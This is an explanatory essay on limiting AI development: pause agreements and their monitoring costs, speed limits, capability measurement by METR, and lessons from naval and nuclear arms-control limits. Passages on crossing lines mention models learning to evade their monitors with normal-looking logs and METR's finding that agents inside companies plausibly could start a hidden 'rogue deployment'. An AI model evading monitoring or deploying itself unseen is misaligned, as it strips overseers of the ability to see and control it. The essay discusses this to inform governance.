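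The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the capability gap each month and at first accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it and must rely on its own slower research, so it takes 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

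Suppose both countries pause and the follower later restarts in secret. The gap between them hasn't changed, but the follower has more computing power than it did when the pause began, so it catches up faster. If both countries comply for two years before the follower restarts, the leader's warning time falls by more than half.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Detections per month needed to deter cheating | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
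|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The last two columns come from a simple game. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country resumes development and both get 1.0. If a cheater is caught with probability q, cheating yields 3.2 − 2.2q on average. This equals 2.5 when q is about 32 percent, so a higher chance of being caught deters cheating.

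As the warning time shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to reach the same 32 percent. Each country gains 1.5 from pausing instead of racing and won't spend more than that on monitoring. At Gan's assumed cost, monitoring reaches this limit when the warning time falls below 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause. After that, neither side benefits from a voluntary agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. By comparison, the pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario lasts five years.

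Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates aren't forecasts. The direction of the result is more reliable, because it follows from computing power growing while capabilities stay fixed. Under the same assumptions, a treaty that also froze the stock of chips would stop the follower's catch-up time from shrinking, which is a good reason to combine a pause with the chip controls that MIRI proposes.

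Several of the other assumptions probably make an agreement look easier than it would be:

- Deterrence is a low standard. At 32 percent detection, 68 percent of attempts to cheat would succeed. A government that would tolerate only a 10 percent success rate would need over three times as much monitoring as either country is willing to buy, even on the first day.
- Monitoring costs only money and effort. Gan leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn, which are central to Vaynman and Volpe's account and could easily double the cost.
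- The follower is far behind in computing power. If it had as much as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months and no agreement would be possible at the baseline cost.
- The threat to resume racing has to be believable. With the much higher risks in the scenario Gan borrows, where a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, the leader would rather keep waiting than race. The threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research, and the agreement lasts from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

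However, Gan also assumes that being overtaken at any point is a strategic defeat, even though a leader in the model that resumed on schedule would still reach the final milestone first. A leader that cared only about finishing first would have less to fear from cheating.

Gan also finds that cooperation becomes safer and lasts longer, until month 25.5, if both countries commit to the same safety research and inspectors verify it. Keeping algorithms secret also helps, since halving diffusion raises the follower's initial catch-up time to 14.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises it only to 13.3. But the agreement is never guaranteed, because both sides still race if each expects the other to.

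### Reassuring rivals without a treaty

A country that won't stop developing AI could still promise not to use it to destroy its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explores how the United States might make such a promise believable. Patell and Guest worry that another country might attack first if it expected the United States to gain an overwhelming advantage from AI, even if no such advantage is technically possible.

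The promise is easy to make, so a government needs to back it up. It can send a costly signal, such as a public commitment it couldn't break without damaging its reputation. It can also try to make the threatening action difficult or impossible, which Patell and Guest call a "foreclosure guarantee". Their suggestions include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that govern how AI models behave, and changing who can authorize military uses.

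Rivals' promises about advanced AI are harder to rely on than ordinary diplomatic promises. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that has gained enormous power, so an aggressive government could behave well until it had the advantage. The people who made the promise may also lose office or change their minds.

Patell and Guest accept that reassurance would probably fail if a rival were sure that the United States would gain an overwhelming advantage and use it. Rivals are unlikely to be that sure. Suppose a rival sees a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it, and a 40 percent chance that it would then attack. The rival would put the overall chance of an attack at 10 percent. Halving only the last estimate would lower that to 5 percent, which might be enough to prevent a war.

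This kind of restraint requires much less than a pause and doesn't depend on inspecting every data center. But it does nothing about AI that nobody can control, since a government's sincere promise about how it will use its AI doesn't help if the AI doesn't follow the government's instructions.

### US-China contact in late 2026

The United States and China are a long way from an agreement that either could verify. In September 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described a proposal for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week. Afterwards, the two sides agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).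 The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The plan for November was to share testing methods and set up a channel for direct alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later, public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

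At the November summit in Shenzhen, Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety, while President Donald Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Meanwhile, new American restrictions on AI chips were straining relations, according to *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026).

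An incident channel could stop a country from mistaking a rival's accident for an attack. It can't reveal a secret training run, because a cheating country won't report itself. Still, the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first limited strategic missiles, so starting with a channel doesn't rule out agreeing on limits later.

Whether there is time for a slow start is disputed. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) presents an initiative whose organizers want governments, AI companies and security experts to shape the technology together before today's choices become constraints. The history of space weapons supports acting early. Countries banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, when satellites were few and their purposes fairly obvious, but failed to ban anti-satellite weapons once satellites were widespread.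 Missiles are a counterexample, since they became easier to tell from space rockets over time. AI currently looks more like satellites, because armies and companies keep finding new uses for the same models. Delay would help mainly if engineers used the time to develop a way to tell permitted from forbidden computing, such as chips that can prove what kind of work they have done without revealing the model.

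## Gradual progress and the difficulty of choosing where to stop

Even if two rivals could inspect each other's data centers perfectly, they would still have to agree on where to stop. Nuclear weapons offered an obvious place because a bomb is either nuclear or not. AI models improve gradually, and nobody has found a point on the way to superintelligence that everyone would recognize when it was reached. Outsiders would find it hard to tell when a company had crossed most of the proposed points.

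### Why "none" is easier to keep than "some"

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) why enemies keep some limits during a war (long extracts are reprinted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, 2026). Britain and Germany both had poison gas in the Second World War, and neither used it against the other's troops. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned gas, but Schelling thinks it only gave the two sides a rule they could keep if they wanted to, and that they kept it because they feared retaliation. They might have settled on a milder rule, such as allowing gas only against soldiers or only in defense. But enemies who can't negotiate have to guess which rule the other side has in mind, and "no gas" is the easiest to guess.

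Schelling says the same of nuclear weapons in the Korean War. Once a country has used a few, it has no obvious place to stop: "Ten nuclears? Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?" The line against any use holds because everyone expects everyone else to treat the first nuclear explosion as a turning point, and each year without one strengthens that expectation. The damage alone doesn't explain it, since a small nuclear bomb may do no more harm than an equal weight of ordinary explosive. Schelling even thought that if the United States had wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons later, it would have had a strong case for using some in Korea, even without a military need, so that people would stop thinking of them as special.

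Game theorists call a solution that stands out in this way a focal point. The Strategy Bridge's *The Threatening Space Between Napoleon and Nukes* quotes Schelling's worry: "There is no stable focal point except at the extremes."

The argument is strongest when enemies can't talk to each other. Schelling accepted that negotiators with enough time and lawyers could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere, so an AI treaty could in principle set any limit. Even in negotiations, a conspicuous line helps because there are too many possible compromises to argue over. The line can be arbitrary, like a line of latitude, which is conspicuous because it is already on everyone's map.

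### How small steps add up

Suppose each new AI model is 20 percent more capable than the last, and evaluators can't reliably detect a difference of less than 50 percent. Evaluators who compare each model only with the previous one won't see a clear change, but the tenth new model will be about six times as capable as the one they started with.

Each step also looks harmless because the current model is in use and hasn't caused a disaster, and the next one is much like it. Anyone who objects has to explain why this step is dangerous when the last one was fine. Competition also shifts the baseline for judging each step. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, for example, lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

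This reasoning has some merit, since the last model is usually the best evidence about the next. But it fails if the danger rises abruptly at some level of capability, for instance when a model first becomes able to evade its monitors. A long run of safe releases below that level would provide very little evidence about the release that crosses it.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) quotes Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1872 that he feared the speed at which machines were changing, not any of the existing machines. In Butler's novel *Erewhon*, the citizens decide to destroy the more advanced machines and then have to decide which ones count. After years of arguing over a type of laundry mangle, they agree to destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years.

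### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments could easily change its course, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have formed around it, and change is slow and expensive. By the 1970s, for example, there was good evidence that leaded petrol was harming children, but car engines and refineries depended on it, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. Collingridge advised favoring technologies that people can correct cheaply if they turn out badly.

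The dispute over when to slow AI follows this pattern. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents and could do little deception or hacking. He compares studying them for alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, so he believes an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the risk. Koh and Sanguanmoo, economists at MIT, also call the 2023 pause proposal premature in hindsight, since more powerful models have done no significant harm and have taught people a great deal.

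Barnett at MIRI replies that every year of waiting also removes options, because chips spread and algorithms improve. Carlsmith wants to start by "building the brakes", or creating the ability to stop if the evidence gets worse. In Carlsmith's view, someone who admits that survival might require a halt, but has no way to bring one about, is planning to die in that case. Carlsmith also warns that a badly timed pause could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer, or let unused progress build up and arrive all at once when the pause ends.

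These positions conflict less than they seem to. Amodei makes a good argument about what researchers could have learned during a halt in 2023, but it isn't an argument against tracking chips that year, when there were far fewer to track. It could also justify delaying a halt indefinitely, because next year's models will always be more informative than this year's. Amodei avoids this by saying that the extra time must come before models reach "critical levels of capability", but that requires someone to know where those levels are.

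### A mathematical case for speed limits

Koh and Sanguanmoo model a company that chooses a technology's scale, xₜ, in each period t. It can't scale back down, so xₜ ≥ xₜ₋₁. The technology is either good (θ = 1) or dangerous (θ = 0), and at the start nobody is sure which. Society's payoff each period, v(θ, x), rises with x if the technology is good and falls with x if it is dangerous.

The company gets g(v), where g is an increasing convex function with g(0) = 0. Convexity makes the company more willing to gamble than society, either because other people bear part of the harm or because the company takes a disproportionate share of the gains. The company and society both discount the next period by a factor β between 0 and 1, so delayed benefits are worth less to them. People learn about θ both by scaling up and by waiting, and the company always knows at least as much as the regulator.

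An adaptive speed limit is a cap cₜ that the regulator updates as it learns. The company may go up to the cap freely and may never exceed it. To find the caps, the regulator works out what it would do if it controlled the technology itself, which is to choose the path that maximizes

E[v(θ, x₁) + βv(θ, x₂) + β²v(θ, x₃) + …].

Let W be the highest value it can reach. The main theorem is that

max over policies of (min over what the company might know and want of society's expected payoff) = W,

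and that these caps achieve it. No tax or other rule in the model can guarantee society more. A further theorem shows that, if there are finitely many technology levels, the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through.

The main idea of the proof is that the company likes risk more than society does, so if even the company prefers to stay below the cap, society is better off too. The regulator therefore only needs to prevent excessive speed, and can leave the company free to slow down when it privately learns bad news.

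A two-year example with made-up numbers shows the trade-off. At full scale (x = 1) the technology brings society 10 a year if it is good and costs 15 a year if it is dangerous, and at smaller scales both figures shrink in proportion. The chance of danger is 30 percent, so full scale is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 a year on average. β is 0.9. A year at one-fifth of full scale always reveals whether the technology is dangerous, while a year of waiting at zero reveals it half the time. (This simplifies the model, since here only time already spent at a given scale teaches anything.)

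| Choice in year 1 | Value in year 1 | Expected value in year 2 | Total with β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scale | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.75 |
| One-fifth scale | 0.5 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 3 = 6.1 | 5.99 |
| Wait | 0 | 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 4.75 | 4.28 |

Going to full scale at once is better than doing nothing, but starting small is better still, because society can then stop at one-fifth if the news is bad. This option value of going slowly comes from irreversibility. If the company could withdraw a dangerous technology completely, it should go to full scale at once and withdraw if necessary, for a total of 2.5 + 0.9 × 7 = 8.8. Impatience also favors going to full scale at once. With β at 0.5, the total is 3.75 for full scale and 3.55 for the small start.

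Now suppose the company bears only a third of any losses. Without a cap, it would choose full scale, which is worth 10.45 to the company, compared with 7.13 for the small start. The regulator should therefore cap the first year at one-fifth, then raise the cap to full scale if the technology proves good. If the company's private tests showed danger on the first day, it would voluntarily stay at zero and spare society a loss of 5.7.

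The model has one company and one regulator, so there is no rival country to overtake a company that obeys. The regulator can measure x exactly and enforce the cap perfectly. It also knows how to interpret what it sees, whereas an AI that behaved well only while it was weak could badly mislead a real regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if time also allows people to make a dangerous technology safe, but they leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

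The model is also in tension with Schelling's point that rivals find it easiest to keep a fixed limit, because its best cap changes whenever there is new evidence. A national regulator can publish a new number, but two hostile governments would have to renegotiate each time, and each might suspect the other of interpreting the evidence to suit itself. The result is therefore a better argument for speed limits within a country than between countries.

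### What METR found in November 2026

Limiting AI progress requires a way to measure it, and the best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports METR's latest results on the abilities of public models that are relevant to AI research. METR gives models tasks that people have also attempted and rates each task by how long it takes a person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time.

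In METR's earlier results, the time horizon doubled every four months, and the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that the newest models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows by 21 percent a month and tenfold in a year. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the leading model's horizon was about five hours in January 2026. Cotra, who now works at METR, had guessed that it would be 24 hours at the end of the year.

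Models did much worse on tasks that required judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Measurement is getting harder mainly because the tests have few tasks left that models can't do. Cotra explains that METR has few very long tasks, and that for many of them it has had to estimate how long a person would need. One model released in early 2026 could complete tasks of an estimated 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If that length doubles every four months, models take more than a year to go from the bottom of the interval to the top.

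The speed of AI progress is easier to establish than the level of capability. METR measures capability by time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis allowing for errors in those human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is over four months of progress at the latest rate. This favors limiting the speed of progress over setting a fixed capability ceiling, at least if regulators use this measure. But if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time could be wrong as well.

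Equal proportional gains in the time horizon aren't equally difficult, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, for AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take them two minutes. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

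The choice of tasks may matter even more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on AI's performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A treaty that capped AI at "one week of human work" would therefore set very different limits depending on which tasks the inspectors used.

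### Who could see a line being crossed

AI's effects on the world might still cross a clear line even if test scores rise smoothly. The obvious candidate is the automation of AI research, since it could make everything afterwards much faster. Anthropic has already written such a line into its safety policy. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company crosses this line when AI has plausibly caused capabilities to advance at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research.

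METR spent months inside Anthropic investigating this. It estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thought AI was probably responsible for much of the gain but had no decisive evidence (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks METR's investigation shows that it already has.

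So well-informed people disagree about whether a company has crossed its own line. Outsiders have even less evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A rival government would want to see that evidence before agreeing to hold back.

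Another possible line is the point at which developers can no longer monitor their models. This would be a sensible place to stop, but developers might cross it without noticing, because a model that has learned to evade its monitors produces logs that look the same as those of a well-behaved model. Outsiders would also need extensive access to check. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), evaluators had to use the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about them, to judge the models' capabilities, alignment and monitoring. They concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing.

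A more concrete version would require models to reason in text that people can read. A developer either trains a model to reason in an unreadable form or it doesn't, which is close to the all-or-none distinction Schelling wanted. But an inspector would have to examine the model to check, and readable reasoning can still be misleading.

Superhuman performance across all tasks is the easiest of these to observe, at least for models on public sale, because anyone can test them. But companies keep their strongest models to themselves for a while, so the public would find out late. It is also a poor place to stop, because models already outdo most people at some kinds of work while failing at others, and they would probably surpass people at AI research long before they did so at every task.

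A general halt has an advantage over any of these thresholds because "no new frontier models" is about as simple as "no gas". Negotiators would still have to decide when an improved model counts as new, since a company can make an existing model considerably more capable through further reinforcement learning, better software tools or more computing power at inference.

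## Numerical limits in arms control and how they were evaded

Governments have been signing arms treaties with intermediate numerical limits for a century, and several lasted more than a decade, although Schelling doubted that a limit could be stable anywhere except at the extremes. The parties mostly kept to the limits, then put their money and talent into whatever the limits did not cover.

A numerical limit on weapons can fail at any of several steps. Negotiators have to choose a countable quantity to stand in for a danger that can't be counted. They also need a rule for what counts, such as whether to include missiles in storage, and a way to check compliance. Engineers then design the best weapon the rule allows. Most of these treaties also expire, so the parties eventually have to decide whether to keep the limit.

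### Battleships and 10,000-ton cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning battleships they could hardly afford. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. The treaty, published in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited the total weight of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) as they were replaced. The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches, and with a few exceptions nobody could start building one for ten years. The treaty required the five navies to scrap more than 1.6 million tons of capital ships, old and new, according to Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*.

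The limits applied to "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve boiler water. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons each, although the limit for such ships was 33,000. American officials justified the difference with a clause that let navies add up to 3,000 tons of protection when they rebuilt existing ships.

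The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspections and relied on governments to tell each other the size and building dates of their new capital ships and carriers. A battleship was hard to hide, but outsiders couldn't easily tell how much it weighed. When an Italian cruiser put into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British discovered that it was well over the treaty's weight limit.

The treaty's biggest gap was in smaller warships, which it limited to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but not in number. The negotiators had argued so heatedly over numbers that they gave up on limiting them, according to the blog Naval Gazing (2018), and they took the size limit from an existing British class. The maximum soon became the standard, since no admiral wanted an 8,000-ton cruiser that might have to fight a 10,000-ton one. The five navies built about 60 cruisers with 8-inch guns between the wars.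 Britain wanted 70 cruisers to police its empire and couldn't afford that many at the new size, so it pressed for lower limits in 1927 and 1930, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare.

Japanese designers were especially inventive:

- The 1922 treaty counted a ship as an aircraft carrier only if it exceeded 10,000 tons, so Japan planned one of about 8,000.
- A 1930 treaty set separate totals for cruisers with guns above and below 6.1 inches. Japan built "light" cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns and later replaced them with 8-inch ones.
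- The 1930 treaty exempted ships of 600 tons or less. Japan put so many weapons on its small torpedo boats that one capsized in a storm in 1934.

Negotiators responded with longer definitions. By 1936, the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* defined minor classes of ship by what they lacked, such as torpedoes, guns above 6.1 inches or a speed of more than 20 knots.

The limits ended because Japan no longer accepted its share. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, navy minister Katō Tomosaburō recognized in 1922 that Japan could tolerate a smaller fleet if the Americans also had to shrink theirs. But many Japanese officers found it humiliating to be limited to 60 percent of the American tonnage. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936. The next year Japan began building the *Yamato*,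 a battleship with 18-inch guns and nearly twice the treaty's maximum weight.

### Launchers and warheads in SALT I

By the late 1960s, American officials worried about a nuclear first strike. If one side could destroy most of the other's missiles on the ground, both would have a reason to strike first in a crisis. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) dealt with this by limiting launchers, which satellites could photograph. The SALT I Interim Agreement of May 1972 froze missile silos at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union but did not limit bombers or warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

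Satellite images can't show how many warheads are inside a missile. Since 1968, the United States had been testing MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which let one missile send warheads to separate targets. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) shows that some officials foresaw the problem. Gerard Smith, who directed the US arms control agency, argued for a MIRV ban in 1969 and warned that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger preferred to keep the American lead.

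In June 1972, Kissinger's deputy counted about 5,900 American warheads on 1,710 missiles, roughly 3.5 each, against 3,700 Soviet warheads. But the Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974 and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. Over the decade after SALT I, the two countries added 12,000 warheads, according to Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions*.

MIRVs also made a first strike more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would need 2,000 missiles, twice as many as it has. With ten warheads per missile, it would need only 200 and would have 800 left. The danger of a first strike could therefore grow even while both sides obeyed the limit on launchers.

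American officials disagreed about what to count instead. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's official history *SALT II*, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger wanted to limit throw weight, the payload a missile can lift, because large Soviet missiles could eventually carry many powerful warheads. He thought counting MIRVed missiles was of little use, since the American Poseidon had MIRVs but was too weak and inaccurate to destroy a silo. Kissinger and his staff leaned toward quantities that the Soviets might agree to limit. Schlesinger's department also believed that American silos could never be safe without limits on missile accuracy, but accuracy is much harder to observe than a silo.

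SALT II, signed in 1979, partly solved the problem of telling which missiles carried MIRVs. Once a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them, as EBSCO explains. Each side could watch the other's flight tests, so it no longer needed to look inside the missiles. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but both countries largely kept to its limits until 1986.

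### Explosions above 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974 prohibited underground nuclear weapons tests of more than 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield at Hiroshima. The limit took effect only in March 1976, and the United States used the interval to test several larger warheads, some in the last few weeks.

A country could have evaded the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit by calling a large test a civil engineering project. The U.S. Department of State's *PNE Treaty* notes that there is "no essential distinction" between the explosive in a weapon and one for peaceful purposes. A second treaty in 1976 therefore applied the same limit to individual peaceful explosions.

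The main difficulty was measuring the yield. Seismologists estimate it from the strength of the tremor, but the same explosion produces a stronger distant signal in some kinds of rock than in others. If magnitude rises by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield, overestimating the magnitude by 0.3 multiplies the estimated yield by 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, which makes a legal test of 150 kilotons look like one of nearly 380. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, but many seismologists thought American analysts hadn't allowed properly for the harder rock at the Soviet test site.

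The solution was to measure from close up, and in 1988 each country let the other's scientists bring equipment to one of its own tests. In the hydrodynamic method, a cable runs down a hole near the bomb, and the rate at which the shock wave crushes it reveals the yield. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits these joint experiments with leading to ratification, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990, more than 16 years after it was signed. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each government had announced in 1976 that it would observe the limit before ratification. A formal treaty evidently isn't always necessary, though years of false or exaggerated accusations did not help the two countries trust each other.

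### New START and what followed it

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, came much closer to counting actual warheads. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and count the warheads on it. The host could cover the warheads to protect its secrets, as long as inspectors could still count them. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, and every missile had its own identifying mark.

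The counting rule for bombers was much looser. Each bomber counted as one warhead, though it could carry 16 to 20. The reason was that both countries normally keep bomber weapons in storage, so inspectors would have found none on the planes. A country with 60 bombers could therefore stay within the limit with 2,450 weapons available, 1,490 on missiles and 960 in storage for its bombers. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) complained that the treaty didn't require either side to destroy a single warhead. The treaty also permitted modernization, and Russia developed a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile that fell outside its definitions.

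Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine. In September 2025 it offered to keep the main limits for a year after the treaty's end, but the United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

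Those six months ended without a replacement. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). In November the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no steps toward limits, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that it contained no timetable.

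A new limit is harder to agree on because China had only roughly 600 warheads in 2025, far fewer than the United States or Russia. An equal ceiling near the old limit would let China more than double its arsenal, while a freeze at current levels would make its inferiority permanent, which is roughly what Japan came to resent about the naval ratios. China has traditionally refused to negotiate until the other two make deep cuts. President Xi Jinping's statement in Shenzhen left out that condition, but Trump said the same morning that China wanted the United States to give up 2,000 weapons in return for China stopping its buildup.

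### A rule for suppliers instead of a treaty

The G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987, and it now has 35 members. They agree to refuse nearly all exports of complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km. The payload limit is about the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and the range limit is about the shortest distance that would matter strategically in the regions the founders worried about. The regime has no treaty or inspectors. Each member enforces the rule through its own export laws, so buyers don't have to agree to anything.

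Manufacturers also designed missiles to fall just under this limit. Russia's export version of the Iskander missile has an advertised range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg. A buyer can also get more range by reducing the payload, so members are supposed to consider what a missile could do as well as its advertised specifications.

Supplier pressure helped end the Condor II, a missile that Argentina was developing with Egyptian and Iraqi money. But North Korea, which never joined, sold missiles to Iran and Pakistan. Members also loosened the rule when it cost them sales. In 2020, when China was already selling armed drones abroad, the United States stopped applying the strictest treatment to slower drones.

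### Whether the limits only moved the competition

The cruisers and MIRVs could be read as evidence that arms limits only redirect competition. The official history of SALT goes further and says that leaving MIRVs and modernization unrestricted made the arms race worse.

The timing doesn't fully support the claim that SALT I caused the competition in MIRVs. The United States had stopped adding missiles in 1967 and began testing MIRVs in 1968, well before there was any agreement to evade. SALT I did fail to stop the competition, and *SALT Treaties* partly blames a year's delay in opening the talks, during which the United States developed MIRVs far enough that the negotiators placed no restrictions on them.

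The freeze probably also limited the Soviet buildup. Before it, the Soviet Union was deploying about 200 land-based missiles a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Another five years at that rate would have added 1,000 missiles, and the Soviets could later have put several warheads on each. Nobody knows whether they would have kept up that pace, but warhead numbers could easily have grown faster without the agreement.

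The naval figures support the same conclusion. Sixty cruisers of 10,000 tons total 600,000 tons, less than half the tonnage scrapped under the Washington Treaty, and navies would have built some of those cruisers anyway. But much of the scrapped tonnage was old, so the comparison overstates what the treaty achieved.

When a treaty limits one weapon, which weapon replaces it matters more than how much competition shifts. Cruisers are less dangerous than battleships, so the Washington Treaty's signatories were better off when competition shifted to cruisers. But a MIRVed missile makes a first strike more attractive than several single-warhead missiles would. Navies also turned to aircraft carriers, and the Washington Treaty limited the carriers but not their aircraft. By 1941 carrier aircraft could sink battleships, so the treaty had set its strictest limits on a ship that was becoming less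 important.

### Which limits worked best

Numerical limits seem to have worked better when outsiders could observe the limited quantity, designers couldn't easily substitute something else for it, the quantity closely tracked the danger, and the parties found their relative positions acceptable. The ratings in the table are rough. The table includes the 1972 missile defense treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed alongside the SALT I freeze.

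| Limit | Visible from outside? | Hard to substitute? | Close to the danger? | Acceptable balance? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | Number yes, weight less so | Partly | At first | Until Japan objected | Lasted until 1936 |
| Missile launchers, 1972 | Yes | No | No | Disputed in Washington | Kept, but warheads multiplied |
| Missile defenses, 1972 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | For 30 years | Lasted until 2002 |
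| Test yields, 1974 | Poorly until 1988 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Still in force |
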